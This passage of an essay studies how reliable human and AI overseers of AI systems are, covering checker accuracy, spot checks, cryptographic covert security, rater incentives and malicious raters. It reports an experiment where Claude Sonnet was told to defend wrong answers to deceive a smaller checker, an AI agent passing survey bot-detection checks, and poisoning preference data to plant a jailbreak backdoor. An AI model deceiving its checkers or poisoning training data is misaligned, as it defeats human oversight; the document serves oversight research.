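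Here e is the effort she spends on a check, ξ is her expertise and tools, and ℓ is the cognitive load, or how much she has to read and keep in mind. The function f lies between 0 and 1 and rises with effort and expertise. The function r rises with expertise, so the same load affects an expert less. In one example, f is 99.5%, and a load of 0.20 with r ≈ 3.4 lowers c to 93.8%.

Fatigue limits the number of rounds and can also lower c from one round to the next. In another example, c starts at 98.5% and drops by a tenth of a percentage point per round, q is 0.2, and the error limits are 10% for false claims and 20% for true ones. Two checks are enough to meet the first limit, and a twelfth would exceed the second, so a review of two to eleven checks is certified. Real fatigue can lower c much faster, as it probably did among Anthropic's testers.

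If she divides a fixed amount of effort among the checks, a longer review also leaves less for each. In a version of the example where she divides it equally, reviews of two to four checks are certified when her total effort is 20 units, and reviews of two to ten checks are certified when it is 180.

Engineers use similar formulas to estimate how often nuclear power plant staff make mistakes. One method starts with a basic error rate and multiplies it by factors for available time, stress, complexity, experience, fitness for duty and other conditions. Baweja, Coles and colleagues interviewed eight specialists about such methods for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (*Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, 2023). The specialists generally described the form of their formulas, which often multiply the factors, as a historical convention.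 The few studies that had tested how the factors combine seemed to favour adding them. Most of the specialists also believed that the factors influence each other, although most of the methods treat them as independent.

Even less evidence supports the formula for c. Zhang and colleagues call it illustrative, chose its numbers themselves, and say that a designer would have to justify each resulting value of c separately.

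### Several small checks or one large one

The formula explains how several small checks can succeed where one large check fails. Suppose an AI claims that a matrix C, a 20 × 20 table of numbers, is the product of two other matrices, A and B. The reviewer can multiply A and B herself and compare the result with C. If she makes no mistake, she will find any error.

Or she can use a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. She tosses a coin for each column of C and adds up the columns whose coins land heads. She then uses A and B to work out what this sum should be, which takes much less arithmetic than computing the full product. If C is wrong, the two sums differ at least half the time.

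Zhang and colleagues compare the two methods for the same total effort, with limits of 5% for accepting a false claim and 10% for rejecting a true one:

| | One full multiplication | Five random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of carrying out each check correctly | 93.8% | about 99.1% |
| Upper limit on accepting a false claim | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| Lower limit on accepting a true claim | 93.8% | 91.1% |
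| Certified | No | Yes |

If she does the full multiplication, a single slip may let a false claim through, whereas with the random tests a false claim has to pass all five. A true claim also has to pass all five, so she must do each test correctly about 98.9% of the time to match 95% accuracy on the full multiplication. Splitting the work therefore helps only if it makes each check much easier.

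The result also depends on the assumed loads. If the load of the full multiplication is 0.10 instead of 0.20, she carries it out correctly 96.6% of the time, and it is certified too. The example shows that small checks can have an advantage, but gives little evidence of how often they do.

### Judging one step at a time

Small steps can still be hard to judge, as they were in an experiment that the research organisation Ought (2020) describes in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. The judges hadn't read the review, and each saw only one step of the argument. The claim passed only if they considered every step likely to be valid. This approach is called factored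 evaluation.

On average, seven or eight people judged each step of the 49 arguments, which had about four steps each. They often disagreed widely. Under one way of combining their judgements, 9 of the 25 false claims passed and 12 of the 24 true ones failed, which is little better than chance. With settings that Ought chose afterwards to keep false acceptances low, only one false claim passed, but 14 true ones failed.

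In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges overlooked missing evidence. One argument claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic take on history, and nobody noticed that the subclaims didn't link the excitement to the politics.

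In 8 of the 12 false rejections, the experts had also made mistakes when they wrote the claims or built the arguments. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, both a and c were too low. Ought's own staff wrote the claims, and they picked the settings after seeing the data, so the exact counts deserve little weight. The disagreement among judges is harder to dismiss, because it means that whether a claim was accepted depended heavily on who judged it.

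The organiser has an easier job, since she only compares times. Some steps in AI safety research are more like the film reviews, such as deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about some of these steps. Dividing the work would still help if each step were easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true.

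Dividing a review into subtasks can also leave out the question the review was meant to answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks showed what a conversation was about, but nobody had to judge whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

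### Simulations without humans

No experiment has yet tested the protocol on people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which a second AI model plays the human, and most of the runs come from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). The first model answers a multiple-choice question and gives three to five supporting claims. In each of up to 12 rounds, the second accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. An answer counts as accepted only if the first model never changed it.

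They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many academic fields.

| Test | Answering model | Checking model | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
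| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Haiku was a useful checker on GPQA Diamond, but on the harder test it accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones, perhaps because it did not know enough to challenge the false ones. In these GPQA Diamond runs, 94% of the answers Haiku accepted were right, and it accepted 55% of all answers. But Sedoc and colleagues report 84% and 77% as their main result for the same two models, presumably from different runs or settings.

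In a further test, Sonnet received the correct answer and instructions to defend a wrong one. Haiku, the checker, accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers. When the instructions added that the checker was a smaller model and that Sonnet should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI rewarded in training for deceiving its checker might get more wrong answers accepted than Sonnet did in either case.

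These rates do not estimate c or q for a human reviewer. The checking model drew no requirements from a list, kept no evidence score, and could accept an answer without asking any questions. It also doesn't get bored or tired, so "fatigue" in these runs means only the 12-round limit.

### Limits that must hold after every history

Everything in the theory depends on q and c, which the designer has to supply. Both must hold in every round, whatever happened earlier, including unnoticed mistakes.

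For the schedule, q is the easy part, because the list is complete and the AI can't influence the draw. If the AI withholds a record, the check fails. This is an advantage over ordinary questioning. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes experiments in which judges questioned a single adviser who might be dishonest. In 52% of the wrong verdicts, the adviser was dishonest and the judge had failed to get key evidence out of them.

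But an organiser who notices something odd will want to follow it up, and the AI can then steer her towards harmless oddities. Zhang and colleagues therefore let her reserve a fixed average share of the rounds for random draws, without telling the AI which rounds. The evidence score relies only on the random draws to expose errors. If random draws make up a fifth of the rounds, the schedule with 100 requirements needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332.

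The AI has more influence over c. It could cite the right entries but give one time in London time and the other in Paris time, or bury both in a long explanation. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of presentation by showing 125 students AI-written solutions to school maths problems, either as plain text or in one of three interactive formats. Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with plain text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram. Nine out of ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called them all wrong would have scored 90%. How often students located the faulty step is more informative, and they did so 66.1% of the time with text and 85.2% with the diagram. Nobody had designed the text to confuse them, so an AI that tried to might push the rate lower.

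Explanations can do harm even when people have a reason to be careful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement but still accepted more of an AI's answers when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Recchia and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI advisers argued for an assigned answer. Stronger advisers made judges agree with them more often and reduced the judges' accuracy.

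The type of explanation seems to matter, though. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations that extracted the relevant evidence and related it to the AI's verdict did not make people rely more on wrong advice. It warns that selective quotation could still mislead. A designer would therefore do well to let the AI only cite records in a fixed format.

An average success rate can't establish c, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a study finds that organisers notice half of the conflicts they examine. If every organiser has an even chance of noticing each conflict, 59 checks keep the probability of wrongly accepting the schedule with ten requirements below 5%. But the average would be the same if half of the organisers noticed every conflict and the others never noticed this kind, because they think a speaker can leave one session early to join another. The schedule would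 then pass about half the time, and more checks would barely change this.

Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that would compare one large check with small checks, and evidence people receive at the start with evidence they have to request. To distinguish the two groups of organisers, it would also have to give each person the same kind of conflict several times. Even then, it would measure c only for the ways the researchers had thought of to present the evidence.

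## Covert overseers: people who cut corners when they expect not to be caught

Covert participants cut corners when they expect not to be caught. An organiser, for example, may miss a scheduling conflict because she skipped the comparison that would have revealed it, reasoning that nobody would find out. A real risk of discovery might have changed her decision. An organiser who mistakenly believes that a speaker can leave one session early is different, because she will miss the conflict however hard she tries.

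### Detection in proportion to cheating

Aumann and Lindell had in mind businesses, diplomats, and even country club members electing their president. Such people may cheat, but they can't risk the embarrassment of being caught.

The obvious definitions of a covert participant don't work. One of them requires that no efficient test can distinguish her messages from an honest person's. This excludes someone who should toss a fair coin but makes heads twice as likely as tails, because a long series of tosses would expose her. Yet if she tosses only once, a head doesn't prove that she cheated. The definition also offers no protection against someone who accepts a one-in-a-million risk of being caught.

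Another definition would require the honest parties to catch every cheater with probability at least κ, the deterrence factor (unrelated to the κ that measures agreement between raters). If κ is 1/2 and somebody cheats only one time in a hundred, the honest parties can catch her at most 1% of the time, so no protocol could meet the requirement.

Aumann and Lindell therefore tie detection to the probability of cheating. Let Δ be the largest difference that an efficient test can find between the real protocol and the ideal world. Up to a negligible error, the definition requires

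Pr[the honest parties announce that she cheated] ≥ κ · Δ.

For κ = 1/2, they must catch the occasional cheat at least 0.5% of the time. Cheating here means achieving something that would be impossible in the ideal world. A participant who uses pseudorandom numbers instead of truly random ones breaks the rules but hasn't cheated, because she gains nothing by it.

The definition also requires detection accuracy, which means that honest parties almost never accuse someone who followed the rules. Otherwise, a cheater who was caught could blame a fault in the protocol.

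The deterrence factor describes the protocol, not the participants' character. The protocol guarantees only a chance of detection, though this holds against every efficient attacker, including one who doesn't mind being caught. Whoever uses the protocol has to judge whether a 50% risk of being caught would deter anyone.

### Three versions of the definition

The inequality above is the weakest version, which Aumann and Lindell call the failed-simulation formulation. Its loophole is that a cheater's risk of being caught can depend on the other party's secret choice. Suppose a seller offers two encrypted messages, and a buyer receives the key to one without revealing which. A dishonest seller supplies a working key for the first message and a broken one for the second. Buyers who want the second message discover the cheating, but those who want the first notice nothing.

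The explicit-cheat formulation makes the attacker decide whether to cheat before learning anything. In its ideal world, an attacker who sends the trusted party the instruction "cheat" receives everyone's inputs. With probability κ, the trusted party tells the honest parties who cheated. Otherwise, it doesn't report the cheating and lets the attacker choose the honest parties' results.

In the strong explicit-cheat formulation, the attacker receives the inputs only if the cheating goes undetected. The weaker formulation gives the attacker the inputs even when the cheating is detected, which Aumann and Lindell compare to letting bank robbers keep the money when the police catch them.

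Each version implies the one before it, and the converse fails. Three further propositions place them between the older classes:

- Malicious security implies covert security for every κ, because a malicious attacker can't achieve anything that would require the "cheat" instruction.
- Covert security implies semi-honest security unless κ is zero or negligible. Detection accuracy makes the chance of accusing a semi-honest party practically zero, so κ · Δ is practically zero, and so is Δ. (Here, a semi-honest party may change its input before the protocol starts.)
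- If κ is practically 1, the strong version is equivalent to malicious security, because an attempt to cheat only stops the protocol. In the weaker versions, a cheat whom the others are certain to catch may still have learned their secrets.

### Opening nine circuits out of ten

Aumann and Lindell built their protocol on Andrew Yao's two-party method. One party encrypts the calculation as a "garbled circuit", which the other can run without learning the first party's input. If the first party cheats, it could garble a different calculation, such as one that reveals the other party's input, and the encryption would hide the change.

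In the covert protocol, the first party sends several garbled circuits. The second picks one at random to use and makes the first party open all the others. A single rigged circuit goes undetected only if the second party picks it, so the chance of detection, κ, is 1/2 with two circuits and 9/10 with ten. If the first party rigs more than one, it is certain to be caught.

The journal version, published in 2010, also defends against tricks like the broken key by splitting each input bit into m random shares. With ℓ circuits,

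κ = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

Three circuits and three shares give 2/3 · 3/4 = 1/2, and ten of each give just under 9/10. In a competing protocol against malicious parties, the amount of data grew with a parameter that had to be at least 680.

In the basic model, an honest party who catches a cheat can't prove it to a judge. In 2012 cryptographers added public verifiability, which gives her a certificate of the cheating that she can publish without revealing her own input. Cheats can't forge one to frame an innocent party. A smaller κ may then be enough, because cheats also fear a lawsuit or public disgrace, and a smaller κ saves work. In *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues (2021) consider this model appropriate for a party whose reputation would suffer if it were caught.

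### Planted bombs and known answers

Organisers of chatbot rating use a similar check, although cryptographers did not write these definitions for raters. The organisers mix in known-answer items that look like ordinary tasks. Like the opened circuits, these items produce nothing useful themselves, and they work only if the rater can't tell in advance which answers the organisers will check.

Airports do the same with security screeners. Since real bombs and guns are rare in luggage, software adds recorded X-ray images of them to the scans of some bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require this and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too much. They warn that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. An employer could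 likewise plant dangerous commands among a developer's approval prompts, as Anthropic did in its study, as long as the program never runs them.

Raters can also learn to recognise the tests. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that if the pool of known-answer items is small, workers see the same ones repeatedly and flag them.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, compared hidden and obvious tests. They recruited 90 people online to choose the safer reply in each of nine pairs of chatbot replies. Two pairs were tests, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus of half the base pay. All participants knew about the bonus. For 45 of them, the tests looked like the other items, while for the rest, the same two items included an instruction to select a particular reply.

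| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven items, passed the test | Accuracy on the other seven items, failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Obvious | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The hidden tests seem to identify careful raters better, but each person gave only seven other answers, so the difference may be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder, because everyone could earn it.

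### Audits and duplicates

Many rating tasks have no known answer, because the organiser wants to learn which of two decent replies people prefer. An expert could label a sample of the same items and compare those labels with the rater's. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why this is expensive, using a model in which a rater judges some items carefully and chooses at random on the rest.

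Suppose 70% of careful people prefer the same reply. A careful rater and a careful expert then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the rater chooses at random on a fifth of the items, agreement falls only to 56.4%, and the expert would need a very large sample to notice the difference. On three of four real datasets, even an ideal test would need between 100 and 500 checks per rater. Liu, Wang and colleagues remark that a company that can afford this many checks could hire the experts to do the labelling.

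One proposed check is to give the rater some items twice. If a careful rater repeats her own answer 95% of the time, tossing a coin on a fifth of the items lowers this to 86%, which makes the coin-tossing much easier to detect. But the check works only if lazy raters are inconsistent. Someone who always picks the longer reply, or lets a chatbot decide, may be more consistent than a person who thinks about each item.

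A rater may also disagree with the expert because they hold a different opinion. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) asks whether organisers should remove raters who give too many unexpected answers, and finds that technical reports often justify such design decisions only partly or not at all. If the raters are meant to represent the public, removing those who give unusual answers defeats that purpose.

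### Twenty known-answer items

A rule of thumb cited in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* sets the number of known-answer items at the square root of the number of labels, or 20 for a rater who produces 400. Suppose the organiser flags anyone who misses two or more. A shirker who misses 15% of the items gets a flag with probability

1 − 0.85²⁰ − 20 · 0.15 · 0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.82.

The same calculation gives 0.12 for an honest rater with a 3% slip rate. The table also includes an honest rater whose slip rate has risen to 8% because she is tired. Its figures are calculated as if all misses were independent.

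| Rule for flagging | Shirker, misses 15% | Honest rater, misses 3% | Tired honest rater, misses 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more of 20 | 96% | 46% | 81% |
| 2 or more of 20 | 82% | 12% | 48% |
| 3 or more of 20 | 60% | 2% | 21% |
| 8 or more of 100 | 99% | 1% | 55% |

Under the second rule, if 10 of 100 raters shirk and the others slip on 3%, the organiser can expect to flag about 8 shirkers and 11 honest people, which violates detection accuracy. A garbled circuit is either right or wrong, and a working computer doesn't garble the wrong circuit by accident, so one bad circuit justifies an accusation. A wrong label could come from either shirking or an honest slip.

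With 100 items, the organiser can almost perfectly distinguish the shirker from the rater who slips on 3% of them, and more items would make false accusations against that rater as rare as the organiser likes. But the tired rater's risk of being falsely accused rises to 55%, because she misses more items than the rule allows for.

The answer key can be wrong too. Liu, Cai and colleagues had an AI model choose items it was especially confident about. On most of their datasets, the most confident tenth of its predictions matched the human choice more than 90% of the time, so a key built this way can still contain errors. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, the rater who slips on 3% of items appears to miss 7.7%, and the rule of two misses in 20 flags her 46% of the time.

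The organiser could give a flagged rater another 20 items instead of dismissing her. An honest rater who slips on 3% of items fails both tests only 1.4% of the time, while a shirker who carries on as before fails both 68% of the time. The warning might also make the shirker start reading, which would be better still.

Tolerating a single miss is also a problem because it rewards people who spread their shirking thinly. Suppose a rater makes no honest slips. If she shirks in one batch out of ten and misses 15% of that batch, she has an 82% chance of being flagged. If she spreads the same number of misses over all ten batches, she has a 30% chance of getting at least one flag. A covert protocol would have to keep her risk of being flagged in proportion to how much she cheats, however she distributes it.

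### When shirking pays

Let g be the value of the time a rater saves by shirking, L what she loses if the organiser flags her, and F the probability of a flag. If she cares only about money and leisure, shirking pays when

g > (F_shirk − F_honest) · L.

Under the two-miss rule, shirking raises a rater's chance of losing the bonus by 70 percentage points, so she gains by shirking if the time she saves is worth more than 70% of what she could lose. Flagging after a single miss would catch more shirkers, but shirking would then raise that chance by only 50 points, because careful raters would often lose the bonus too. False accusations therefore weaken the deterrent, as well as being unfair to honest raters.

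The rater keeps the time she saved even if the organiser catches her, so her situation is closer to the explicit-cheat formulation than to the strong one.

L can be small for someone who can buy a new identity, since they have little reason to fear losing the old one. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the researcher Leib Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold the identification numbers of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

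A strict pass mark gives raters a reason to aim just above it. If the organiser tests more items but keeps the same pass mark, a rater can predict her result better, so she can put in less effort and still pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate how much the company loses because it can't observe effort directly. With n test items, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for a pass-or-fail bonus and 1/n for a bonus that rises steadily with the score. Going from 100 to 400 items would cut the loss by a little more than half with the pass-or-fail bonus and by three quarters with the rising one. But Liu, Cai and colleagues note that a steadily rising bonus gives the company less control over how much effort a rater chooses.

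Rewarding a whole team is worse than rewarding individuals. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites a 1982 result by the economist Bengt Holmström that people who share the proceeds of joint work generally put in too little effort if nobody can observe who did what. Suppose five raters vote on each item, each wrong 10% of the time, and share a bonus for correct majorities. One rater's vote changes the outcome only if the other four are split evenly, which happens on about 5% of items.

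### Paying people to check a good AI

Some raters correct an AI's suggestions, and they gain less from checking as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping up a rater's effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate p approaches zero. If pay is a linear function of accuracy and the rater is risk-neutral, the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Ordinary spot checks have the same weakness, because the AI is right on most of the items the organiser checks.

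In a simple version of their model, a rater who chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 finds a share e of the AI's mistakes. Suppose that effort costs her the equivalent of 10e² pence per item, and she earns R pence for each correct answer. If the AI is wrong with probability p, she gains most by choosing e = pR/20. For her to find half of the mistakes, the organiser must pay £1 per correct answer if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and £10 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

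Yin and colleagues propose replacing the AI's suggestion with a wrong one on a share ρ of the items and paying the rater a bonus b for each planted mistake she corrects. Her best effort is then e = ρb/20, which doesn't depend on p. If one item in twenty contains a planted mistake and the bonus is £2, she again finds half of the mistakes, and the bonuses add an average of 5 pence per item to her base pay.

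This works only if she knows the rate and the bonus, responds rationally, and can't recognise planted mistakes without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that people have corrected, which look natural but may be scarce. In their tests on survey and protein data, the method cost 70–80% less than the alternatives for equally precise estimates. But the raters in these tests were simulated and behaved as the model assumes, so real savings could be much smaller.

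The same reasoning applies to the developer with the approval prompts. If her coding agent almost never proposes anything dangerous, she has little to gain from reading its commands. Planting a few dangerous commands and rewarding her for refusing them would give her a reason to read.

### What a penalty can't change

Economists distinguish hidden actions, such as how hard somebody works, from hidden types, such as what somebody knew before starting. Deterrence affects actions, so threatening to withhold a bonus won't teach a contractor shell commands she doesn't understand. Known-answer items can still help the organiser discover this gap in her knowledge and assign her other work.

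Fatigue is partly a matter of choice. A tired rater may be unable to concentrate, but she can take a break, and a bonus might persuade her to. If the organiser pays by the item and sets a tight deadline, however, a penalty only punishes her for a problem the organiser created. Shorter sessions would probably help more.

Cryptographers face a milder form of this problem. Under Aumann and Lindell's basic definition, a party that stops halfway may count as a cheat. They argue that a computer can save its state and resume after a crash, so a permanent failure at the critical moment would look suspicious. They also offer a stricter version of detection accuracy that protects parties who merely stop. Human raters can't recover lost concentration the way a computer resumes from a saved state, so a fair test should allow them to stop without a penalty.

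Known-answer items may not reveal a bias if the organiser shares the raters' mistaken belief, because the answer key then contains the same mistake. Raters earn the bonus by repeating it, so a rater who knows the right answer has a financial reason to give the wrong one.

### Raters who pass with an AI's help

Many crowdworkers already use AI, and an AI may pass quality checks for them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys and tested it with checks including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials.

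Planted mistakes don't solve this, because a rater can paste the item into a different chatbot, which may correct the mistake and earn her the bonus. This does little harm if the organiser only wants correct answers, but an organiser who wants a human judgement to compare with the AI's pays for one and doesn't get it.

The organiser could try to detect the AI directly. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes how Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, tested its own detector on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. The detector classified all of them correctly. No false alarms among 124 people is an excellent result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%, which is far too high for detection accuracy in the cryptographic sense. The detector may also be worse at catching a rater who asks a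 chatbot on her phone and clicks the answers herself.

Another approach is to reward only the agreement between raters that an AI can't explain. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have the organiser label the items with an AI first. The method then compares raters on items with the same AI label. A rater gains a point when she and another rater give the same answer to the same item, and loses one when her answer to one item matches the other rater's answer to a different item.

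Suppose careful raters choose reply A on 70% of the items where the AI prefers A. Two careful raters might agree on 80% of these items, but their answers to two different items match only 58% of the time, so each scores the difference, 0.22, on average. A rater who copies the AI always answers A on these items, so she matches a careful colleague 70% of the time whether or not they are answering the same item, and she scores zero.

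To test this, Zhang, Pang and colleagues replaced some of the raters in real datasets with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, an honest rater scored higher than a cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65–70% for older methods. Some of the real raters scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had difficult items or were already cheating. Dismissing everyone with a low score would therefore lose honest people, so an organiser would do better to use the scores to decide whose work to check.

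The method works best if the organiser uses the same model as the cheating raters. It reliably covers only raters who either judge an item themselves or give an answer that ignores their own judgement. A rater could beat it by working out her own answer to every item and combining it with the AI's in a way that raises her score. But this would take at least as much effort as honest work, and Zhang, Pang and colleagues consider it closer to malicious behaviour than to laziness.

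## Malicious overseers, and when careless people are as dangerous

Audits and bonuses do little against an overseer who wants the wrong verdict more than she wants the money. In cryptographic terms she is malicious, so she can give any verdict, choose when to give a wrong one, and coordinate with other overseers or with the AI itself. She might judge 500 harmless commands correctly, then misjudge the one that matters. In a handbook on privacy-preserving computation, the UN (2023) distinguishes malicious attackers from covert ones, who hold back to stay unobserved. A malicious attacker doesn't need to hide, but may do so when it helps.

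Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, say only that corrupted parties follow the attacker's instructions, so a reviewer's motives don't matter. A reviewer who took a bribe, one who is being blackmailed and one whose account a thief is using are all corrupted in this sense. The attacker may control the same people from start to finish, take over new ones while the protocol runs, or control each of them only for a while.

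### One, two or three hostile votes

Five people who each err independently 10% of the time reach a wrong majority 0.86% of the time. If one of them is hostile and always votes for the wrong verdict, two errors among the other four are enough:

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 · 0.1 · 0.9³ ≈ 0.052.

With two hostile members, a single error among the other three is enough, which happens 27% of the time. With three, the panel is always wrong. People who toss a coin instead of reading do much less damage:

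| Number of such members | Panel's error rate if they always vote wrongly | Panel's error rate if they toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 27% | 8% |
| 3 | 100% | 20% |

A larger panel helps as long as the hostile share stays small. If 5 of 25 members are hostile, the majority is wrong only 0.04% of the time. But honest members' slips count on the hostile side, so the limit is below one half. If a share h is hostile and the others err 10% of the time, a very large panel is reliable only if

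h + 0.1 · (1 − h) < 1/2,

which means that h must be below 44%.

Secure computation has similar thresholds. According to Lindell and Pinkas, parties can perform any joint computation with full guarantees if attackers control less than a third of them, or less than half if everyone can broadcast messages that all the others receive identically. Attackers who control half or more can stop the protocol after learning the result and leave the honest parties without it. *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority* (2007) traces the two limits to papers from 1988 and 1989. Protocols that do without an honest majority are typically more complex and need more communication, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of such protocols.

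The stricter limit of one third applies when a malicious participant can tell different people different things. Suppose Carla tells Ana "yes" and Ben "no". When Ben reports to Ana that Carla said no, Ana can't tell whether Ben or Carla is lying. Carla couldn't do this if she had to post her answer on a public noticeboard. A review panel whose votes all go to one trusted program also avoids this problem, so only the limit from majority voting remains.

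Even a protocol that is secure against malicious parties doesn't stop a hostile reviewer from voting "safe" on a dangerous command, just as the trusted third party in the ideal world can't stop Carla from submitting a false vote. The protocol would guarantee that the program counts her vote correctly and that she can't vote twice, but not that her vote is right.

### Finding the reliable minority

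Majority voting fails when most raters are hostile, but an organiser who judges a few items herself can still find the best ones without knowing whom to trust. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) assumes that only a share α of the raters is reliable. The others may do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.

Reliable raters roughly agree with each other, so they form a large group with similar ratings. If they make up a fifth of all raters, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The organiser rates some random items herself and keeps the group whose ratings best match hers.

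She needs her own ratings too. Suppose 40% of the raters are reliable, and another 40% imitate their pattern with the items shuffled, so that they praise bad items as consistently as the reliable raters praise good ones. She can't tell from their ratings alone which group is reliable. If more than half of the raters are reliable, no other group can be as large, which is why one half matters here too.

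The work per rater doesn't grow with the size of the project if the numbers of raters and items grow together. It is proportional to 1/(βα³ε⁴), and the organiser's work is roughly proportional to 1/(βε²), where β is the share of items she wants to select and ε is the loss of quality she accepts. For α = 20%, β = 10% and ε = 0.1, that means 12.5 million ratings per rater and 1,000 for the organiser, ignoring constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues say the figure for raters is probably not optimal. The result proves that a reliable minority can be enough, but it doesn't provide a practical method.

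A reliable rater in this model may be quite careless. She still qualifies if she matches the organiser's yes-or-no judgement only three times in five, as long as her errors are independent of everyone else's, though the guarantee is weaker. The harder requirement for AI oversight is that the organiser must be able to judge a sample of the items herself. If the AI's work is too difficult for her, she cannot tell which group to trust.

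### Poisoned preference data

A hostile minority far below one half can do damage in training. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tested whether hostile raters could plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only in circumstances the attacker chooses. The raters' preferences are used to train a reward model, which learns to predict them and then scores the chatbot during training. Corrupting 0.5% of the preference data reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful replies in the attacker's chosen circumstances from 75% to 44%. In ordinary circumstances it stayed accurate even with 10% corrupt data, so routine tests would have missed the fault.

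The finished chatbot was harder to corrupt. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the fault survived all of training only if about 5% of the data was corrupt. In the dataset used, 0.5% was 212 comparisons, which one rater could supply, and 5% was about 2,100, which would take five raters labeling about 400 each.

Careless raters mislabel more than 0.5% of items, but their mistakes mostly cancel out if they are random, whereas the hostile raters' labels all push in the same direction. The two percentages are therefore little help in estimating how much carelessness training can tolerate. They may also overstate the danger from people who only choose between two replies, because Rando and Tramèr's attackers wrote prompts as well. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats an attacker who can change only the choice as the most realistic kind, and finds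 that some attacks could achieve the same result with fewer changed labels. According to *SAFER* (2025), research from 2024 found effects when only 0.3% to 0.5% of preference data was corrupt.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence that doesn't try to identify the hostile raters. In the simple kind of model they analyse, reversing a label shifts the direction of training by an amount that depends only on the two replies, so the designer can calculate it in advance. If at most K of N labels are false, the designer removes the K comparisons with the largest possible effect. Let s be the largest effect among those that remain. The false labels can then shift the average direction of training by at most

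K · s / (N − K).

Removing honest data also changes the result, and Yang and colleagues bound this effect separately.

In their main experiment, the researchers reversed 30% of 160,000 labels, which they call a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far the trained model's choices diverged from those of a model trained on clean data. Against an attack on the most influential comparisons, removing data reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Against a more targeted attack, the best version of the defence left a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for a standard precaution that removes no data.

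The designer has to know an upper limit, K, on the number of false labels. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the defence discards more honest data than necessary. When only a small share of labels is false, the defence can do more harm than the attack. The guarantee also covers only the simple model, although Yang and colleagues report preliminary experiments with small models of a more complex kind.

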